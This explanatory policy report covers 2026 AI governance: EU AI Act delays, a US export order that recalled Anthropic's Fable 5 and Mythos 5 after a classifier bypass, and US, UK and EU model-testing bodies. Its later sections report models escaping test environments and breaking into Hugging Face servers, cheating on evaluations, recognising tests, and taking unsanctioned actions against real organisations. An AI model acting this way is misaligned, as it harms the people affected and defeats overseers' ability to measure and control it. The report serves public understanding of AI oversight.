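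Hassabis's forecast is compatible with the delay but leaves little time for another. Legg's makes the delay much harder to defend, because employers could be handing whole recruitment jobs to general agents before the Act requires anyone to check those agents for bias. The Omnibus mostly just postponed the requirements. If standards written for today's systems would be useless for such agents, as someone who agrees with Legg might argue, that would be a reason to rewrite the requirements instead.

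Fast progress would leave fewer older systems exempt. Companies would want to rebuild their products around better models, and a big enough redesign would bring those products under the rules. If progress were slow, an old hiring program could stay on sale and exempt for many years.

The postponed rules and the duties for general-purpose AI models serve different purposes, so the EU can delay one and enforce the other without contradicting itself. It would be reasonable to monitor the most capable models closely while waiting for standards on hiring software, even if AGI were two years away.

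### "Super intelligence" in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government use. AI researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. If the order used the term in that sense, it would imply that the US government thinks AI well beyond Hassabis's AGI already exists.

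The order's legal effect is much smaller. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that agencies must use the new term in future letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants do not change. The order also keeps the existing federal definition of AI, so "super intelligence" now covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including a program that recommends films.

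CAISI became CAISSI, and the State Department extended the "super intelligence" wording to emails, speeches and job titles but kept the old term in legal language, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

The order could have a larger effect later because it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the existing one. If Congress adopted a definition that required superhuman ability, laws that now cover ordinary AI might stop covering it. Wiley also warns of practical problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

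The name "super intelligence" seems to come from marketing rather than forecasting. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. The order cites no other consultation. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called the change an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

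The branding explanation also fits the administration's policy better. Six days before the order, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that might constrain innovation. That position would be surprising from a government that believed it was already dealing with superhuman machines. Because the order uses the old definition and makes no claim about when any capability will arrive, it can't conflict with the EU's timetable.

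### How the EU could correct its dates

The AI Act requires the European Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year, according to the Commission's *Article 112* page. By August 2028, the Commission must also report on whether to add new areas to the high-risk list and whether supervision works. It must report on its review of the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat both reports every four years.

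If a review finds a gap, the Commission can sometimes fix it itself through a delegated act, for example by adding high-risk uses within the areas already listed or changing the compute threshold for systemic risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The period ends early if both tell the Commission that they won't object. Before that period starts, the Commission has to consult experts and draft the act, so even an uncontested change is likely to take more than three months.

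Moving the start dates, banning a new practice or adding a whole new area to the high-risk list requires ordinary legislation, not a delegated act. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, even with legislators working to a deadline. In the central estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the compute needed for a given capability halves in about the same time.

Legislators can respond to a new harm when they already have a suitable bill open. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Parliament backed the proposal in March 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December, about eight months later. Without the Omnibus, the ban's supporters would have needed a separate bill.

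If models advanced much faster than expected, the Commission could use its powers over general-purpose models immediately. It can demand information, run its own evaluations and, for serious risks, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It could not act as quickly on high-risk uses. Even if it added a new use to the list tomorrow, the listing would impose no duties on providers until December 2027.

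The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not the reviews. Under the original calendar, the Commission would have had two years of experience with the rules for listed uses and one year with the rules for products before its August 2028 report. It will now have eight months with the former and none with the latter, because the product rules start on the day the report is due. The new start dates and the old review date make sense together only if problems with the rules show up within a few months. Problems that take longer to appear would miss the 2028 report, and the next report of this kind isn't due until 2032.

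## The June 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose AI model. Congress has given no US agency a power designed for this, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect. It barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both for all users. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that relied on voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

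### From release to recall and back

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong restrictions on hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so whether it was safe to sell depended on its safeguards.

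Two days after the release, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

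| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary testing |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
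| 3 August | The White House says its testing framework is complete |

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change.

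### What the executive order disclaimed

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

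Section 3(c) adds that nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that officials can't use section 3 as their authority for requiring licences, though many readers took it as a promise that the government wouldn't require them. Section 5 leaves intact any authority that an agency already has by law, which includes the current export powers that Congress gave Commerce in 2018. It also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The president gave up very little in section 3(c) because, as Just Security points out, an executive order couldn't have created a licensing system without a statute behind it.

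The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that Commerce "did exactly what the EO promised not to do". This claim overstates the legal position, but it fairly describes how a developer would have understood the order. The voluntary framework works if developers cooperate and a month of early access is enough to find serious dangers before release. A licence requirement imposed after release is useful only if that process has failed.

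Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, reconciled the two by treating the licence as a backstop. He told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). This makes sense as a general policy but fits the June case badly, because Anthropic had cooperated. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. The think tank CEPA notes that both the US and Britain had reviewed Fable 5 beforehand. In Commerce's defence, the framework didn't exist yet, so nobody had agreed what a pre-release review was supposed to settle.

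### The legal basis of the letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security says Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

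The order cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, 15 CFR § 744.22, concerns items that might reach military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Miami Herald, citing an export control expert, reported that Commerce had never used the second provision before.

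The first provision is an odd basis for banning users from Britain and Japan. A bigger problem is that answering a question over the internet may not count as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply, without seeing the weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. It also notes that the Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would hardly be needed if Commerce could already control remote access. Even the AI Diffusion rule did not restrict remote use.

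Commerce's best reply would be that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can use a model's answers for distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this reply would probably fail. Deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority for the order plausible but thought the facts were unclear. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later.

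### What the Amazon report showed

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get help only with the harmless requests in the margin. A more serious bypass (a "jailbreak") unlocks one harmful behaviour, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of them.

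The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several of them, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

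Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic sent it to her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The tests are good evidence that the bypass exposed nothing special in the cases Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker could have got with the same method.

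Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques, and an attacker who is blocked can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors use, so someone who tried 100 times might lose their account.

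The new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't give a rate, but even a low one would affect far more defenders than attackers. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that the classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99% of blocked requests would be innocent.

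When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities. The fix may therefore not have made this ability much harder to access.

According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis of the models, Kessler said assessments were CAISI's job. If both accounts are right, the experts Commerce relied on thought highly of the safeguards that Commerce treated as inadequate. The researchers could still have thought that even strong safeguards weren't enough for a model this good at hacking. Anthropic also doesn't say when they reached their view.

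### A common scale for bypasses

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores each bypass on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer?
- Breadth: for how many different offensive tasks does it work?
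- Ease of weaponisation: how much skill and how many attempts does an attack take?
- Discoverability: how easily can somebody find or obtain the technique?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score very low on capability gain. It might score fairly high on ease, since the company itself described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic presents the scale as a starting point and has asked for criticism. One criticism is that capability gain, like the marginal-risk test for open models, is measured against a baseline that changes. As freely available models improve, the same bypass of the same closed model gets a lower score, although it does as much damage as before. Capability gain is a sensible measure for deciding whether to recall one product, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the world was getting safer.

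### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the order, reported by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a bypass, and that officials "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said they wanted the model back on sale once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks.

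Anthropic's account differs mainly on what officials told it. The company says it received no specific details of the threat, and Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Both accounts can be largely true, since officials may have been asking for a pause to investigate while Amodei was arguing about whether the finding justified one.

The case for a pause was stronger on 12 June than it looks now. Officials had just learned of a way around the safeguards on what Anthropic described as the best hacking model in the world, and Anthropic didn't publish its detailed comparison with weaker models until more than two weeks later. A mistaken pause interrupts service for some days, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence using these models had a factual basis. Officials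 also had no better tool, because no statute let them order a short pause for everyone.

Some of the other evidence is weak. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor couldn't establish why they thought so. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion.

Many people suspected a political motive for the order. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Sacks denied any connection. In August a federal judge ruled that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, but it concerned a different decision by a different department.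 Officials also asked OpenAI in late June to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic 18 days after imposing them, neither of which fits well with a simple vendetta.

### The premises behind the order

The letter could work as written only if Anthropic could tell foreigners from Americans. Anthropic couldn't do this at short notice, so the rule cut off hundreds of millions of people, including US citizens. Checking passports at sign-up wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many companies build models into their own tools, where a foreign employee may use one unnoticed.

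Nationality is also a poor measure of how dangerous a user is. The letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a British hospital. Commerce seems to have recognised this. Its letter of 26 June relied instead on a list of approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees.

The ban on allies worked against the goal of having foreigners rely on American technology, which underlies both the AI Action Plan and the case for selling chips to China. In June, European politicians saw the risk of that reliance. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Washington didn't mean the order as a "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right, but a buyer choosing a supplier will worry about Washington's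 power to cut off access as well as its intentions.

The order also assumed that a single bypass can be enough to suspend access to a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant, and that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all releases. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Commerce may have thought that a bypass of unknown severity justifies a pause only when the underlying model is unusually dangerous. That would fit an official's comment to Axios that no other model reached the level Mythos had set.

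On that milder reading, the licence requirement and the voluntary framework are in tension but compatible. Both are justified if testing before release usually catches the serious problems and officials use compulsion only for rare failures. But testers can't find every bypass in 30 days, and the public will find some in almost any model within weeks. If officials treat each such bypass as a failure of the review, developers have little reason to volunteer for it.

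### If open models had the same ability

If an open model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 had been available to download on 12 June, the order would not have stopped any competent attacker. It would have taken a useful tool away from defenders and moved some users from a service that Anthropic monitors to private copies of the open model, which nobody monitors. Commerce's main gain would have been leverage over Anthropic, which it used to obtain the promises of 30 June.

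Kimi K2.7 already had the abilities described in Amazon's report. Commerce couldn't usefully have sent the same letter about Kimi, because a Chinese company had released its weights and export law generally doesn't cover published weights. Four House members from both parties asked Commerce whether other public models, including open ones, had the same capability, and whether officials had tested them all against one standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

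The order could at least delay access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so 18 days was between a twelfth and a seventh of the lead. The delay would have been most useful if defenders had spent it using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws, but for the first two weeks they couldn't, because the order covered that model too. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more broadly that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. On 16 July, 15 days after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far.

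### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. The test and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House declined to publish it. Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

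Some critics say the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both describe a licensing system in practice, although the two think tanks seldom agree on regulation. The June order is the critics' strongest evidence. One official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, which seems to conflict with the spirit of section 3(c).

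Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified test. The group argues that secrecy also harms safety research. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts on 26 August, but researchers working on the problem can't tell whether the government tests for such behaviour.

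Keeping the test itself secret makes sense because developers can't train a model to do well on questions they haven't seen. That doesn't justify hiding who gets early access to the strongest models, since such access is worth a lot of money to a security company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also asked the president to publish the framework.

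### Who sets the standard and who applies it

Under the executive order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

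These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they take no money from AI developers. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so their independence from the agency whose judgement they were checking would be less clear.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead make NSA review compulsory, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" on 10 June, two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Like the pending chip bills, Warner's bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

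Commerce could still send another letter even with better assessors and published partner criteria, because section 5 doesn't change its export powers. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, they could make those powers more predictable by publishing a control in a temporary category of the export list. Every developer would then know what was controlled. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. He also said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

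## What the US, UK and EU testing bodies are told to do

When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5, its export office left the technical assessment to CAISI, a testing centre that can't order a company to do anything. Britain's AI Security Institute can't either, but the European Union's AI Office can test a model and then have it taken off the market. These bodies don't all need the same standard of evidence, because a mistake that would need only a correction in a British research report could make a company lose its European customers if the AI Office made it.

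### Three names for the American centre

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which President Biden's administration set up after his 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST (2024), its task was to develop tests and guidelines that would "help accelerate safe AI innovation". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, with a mandate focused on national security and competition. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", but its work changed much less than it had in 2025. The National reported that NIST's consortium of outside organisations interested in AI standards also dropped "safety" from its name.

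NIST lists six tasks for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre helps to write security guidelines and voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, checks adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and coordinates testing with other agencies. It also represents American interests abroad and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

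None of this lets CAISI block a release. NIST (2026) said that the testing agreements of May 2026 drive "voluntary product improvements" and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. Developers often provide models to the centre with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models themselves can do.

A comparison between countries can be reliable despite a fair amount of random error if it averages over many tasks. Bias is more dangerous, and could arise, for example, if testers in the Commerce Department worked harder to get the best results from American models than from foreign ones.

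### The classified tests

Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, put the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the classified tests of hacking ability and gave NIST only a consulting role. A month earlier, CAISI's new agreements had allowed for testing in classified environments. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that most of the system is voluntary, but companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight.

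The split makes sense because the NSA knows a great deal about real attacks that it can't publish. But the secrecy may have spread to the unclassified side. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites press reports from June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. CAISI has since published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but all three are Chinese models, and American ones appear mainly for comparison.

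The NSA also uses the models it assesses. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the agency has tried Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and evaluated how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A June directive tells intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. An agency that wants a model for its own operations isn't a neutral judge of whether others should have it, though it has the expertise.

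The results may matter more than the word "voluntary" implies. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no sources. If the report is true, a classified result can work much like a refused licence, but without published criteria or an obvious way to appeal. The NSA's evidence would then need to be about as strong as a regulator's.

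In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal policy and consulting companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The announcement gave it no testing role. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its named members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from NIST. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so the classified testers have direct access to the task force's leader.

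### British advice and European orders

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or free speech. The institute isn't a regulator, and it gets access to unreleased models through agreements with companies. The institute says it has deepened its agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

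UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* aims to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of what the best models can do. Such advice is useful even when uncertain, as long as the testers explain how uncertain it is, because officials who waited for firm proof would often get it only after newer models had come out. The weakness of the arrangement is that testers who depend on companies to invite them have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

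The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act. It may do so to check whether the model complies, if the provider's documents don't settle this, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

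| Body | Power over a model | What a result is for | Most damaging error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None | Voluntary fixes, and comparisons with foreign models | Bias towards one country's models |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered" | Voluntary review before release, and possibly delay | A mistake that no outsider can see |
| UK AISI | None | Advice to government, developers and the public | Missing a trend |
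| EU AI Office | Can demand access, and the Commission can order withdrawal | Legal decisions | A finding that fails in court |

The EU sometimes needs tests to show that a model lacks certain capabilities, which is harder than showing that it has them. The AI Office may need only one well-documented test in which a model succeeds to show that the model is dangerous. But a provider contesting the systemic-risk label has to show that its model is not among the most capable, so it has a reason not to try very hard to bring out the model's best performance.

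### What ten attempts can show

In July 2026 the British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. In The Last Ones, it tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

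Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts per model, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, from 0.3% to 45% for Kimi K3 and from 35% to 93% for the model with seven successes. If those two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. The difference between six and seven successes is almost no evidence that one American model is better than the other.

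On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is to make the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. When a model fails n independent trials, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 41, p is about 7%. At that rate, someone attacking hundreds of similar flaws could expect some successes, so even 41 failures don't show that a model is harmless.

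The 41 flaws are also all in one piece of software. Evaluators can use a score on them to measure how well a model does on exactly these flaws, or to estimate how well it would do on similar ones. The estimate is more useful to a government but much less certain, because it also depends on how typical the chosen flaws are. NIST argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluators should analyse results with an explicit statistical model, which forces them to decide which of the two they are reporting.

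Using more questions reduces random error. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that score is only about four percentage points. Scale kept the questions private. It also found that models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially harmful.

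### How quickly a test runs out

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four closed models had done so. The testers note that the network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench for its new model, although the company may not have scored the test in the same way as the two governments.

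Two months earlier, the best models in the joint test had achieved the most serious outcome on only about half of the flaws. Once every new model passes a test, the test shows that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far it exceeds that level.

Setup errors can distort a finding too. Suppose testers leave an administrator's password where a model can use it, and the model then breaks into the network on every attempt. The result would show what the model can do with the password, but it might have failed some attempts without it. An adviser can publish the error with the result and let readers judge. If the AI Office based a withdrawal order on the same runs, the provider's lawyers would probably cite the error first in challenging the order.

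Results for the same model can also vary between testers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's score of 100% on ExploitBench doesn't necessarily contradict this, because that test gives a model known flaws in one program, while a hardened target may have no known flaws. But a government that read only one of these reports would form quite a different view of the model depending on which one it read.

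Test results also depend on how much computing an agent may use. In work published in July 2026, AISI found that raising this limit changes an agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast frontier AI seems to improve. The joint test of Kimi K3 capped each network attack at 100 million tokens, which keeps the comparison fair, but a determined attacker could use more.

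Testers can reduce random error by running a test more often. Under the formula above, if a model failed all ten runs, the upper limit on its success rate would still be 26%. Testers would need 299 runs, all failures, to lower that limit to 1%. However, the calculation covers only one network and one method of testing, and repeating a flawed test doesn't correct its flaws.

### Models that cheat or notice the test

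NIST's blog post *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* describes two ways a model can earn a score it doesn't deserve. It may come across information that gives away the solution, or it may satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers can catch some cheating by reading records of what the model did, but a long run produces too much text to read closely, so they increasingly need software to help.

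Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In a comparison between countries, it could change the ranking if one country's models cheat more often or testers catch them less often. Cheating can also be a warning sign, because a model that ignores the rules of a test may ignore other instructions.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. In April 2026, AISI found that an agent in an isolated test environment could identify the institute by name, infer who one of its operators was and reconstruct part of its research history, despite the initial precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often tell tests apart from real use.

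A study by AISI researchers looked for signs of four models sabotaging safety research and found no confirmed case, according to a summary on the website Nexairi. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview was also less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to show, unprompted, that it suspected a test. This evidence is second-hand, and a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

These errors skew results in different directions. Cheating and accidental extra access tend to raise a capability score, while a tight budget lowers it. Awareness of the test can make a model's behaviour look safer than it is. Nobody has shown that the errors cancel out, so a regulator can't correct for them by adding a fixed safety margin.

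Testing can also cause harm. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models in the British institute's cyber tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and that the institute changed its procedures as a result. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and other agencies published ten recommended practices for handling such incidents (NSA, 2026). Testers now have to isolate models more strictly, but this may make tests less realistic and easier for models to recognise.

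### A network for measurement

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Its members include the American and British bodies and the EU's AI Office. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI says the new name reflects a commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven methods. The new name also omits the word "safety", which the American centre had dropped from its own name a few months earlier, and governments with very different policies can accept it.

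The network has done useful technical work. Members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In February 2026 they published a list of key practices and open questions, and in July they met in Seoul to continue that work. Joint testing can also make results more credible. A finding that Kimi K3 trailed American models would be easier to dismiss if it came only from the US Commerce Department.

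But the members haven't agreed on what should follow from a result. Suppose they all tested an American model by the same method and found that it broke into a company network in six of ten attempts. The British institute might publish the finding and warn ministers. CAISI, the American body, might suggest voluntary fixes. The EU's AI Office could open a case that ends in an order to restrict the model in Europe, and CAISI's officials might then have to argue against the order, even though their own test had found the same thing.

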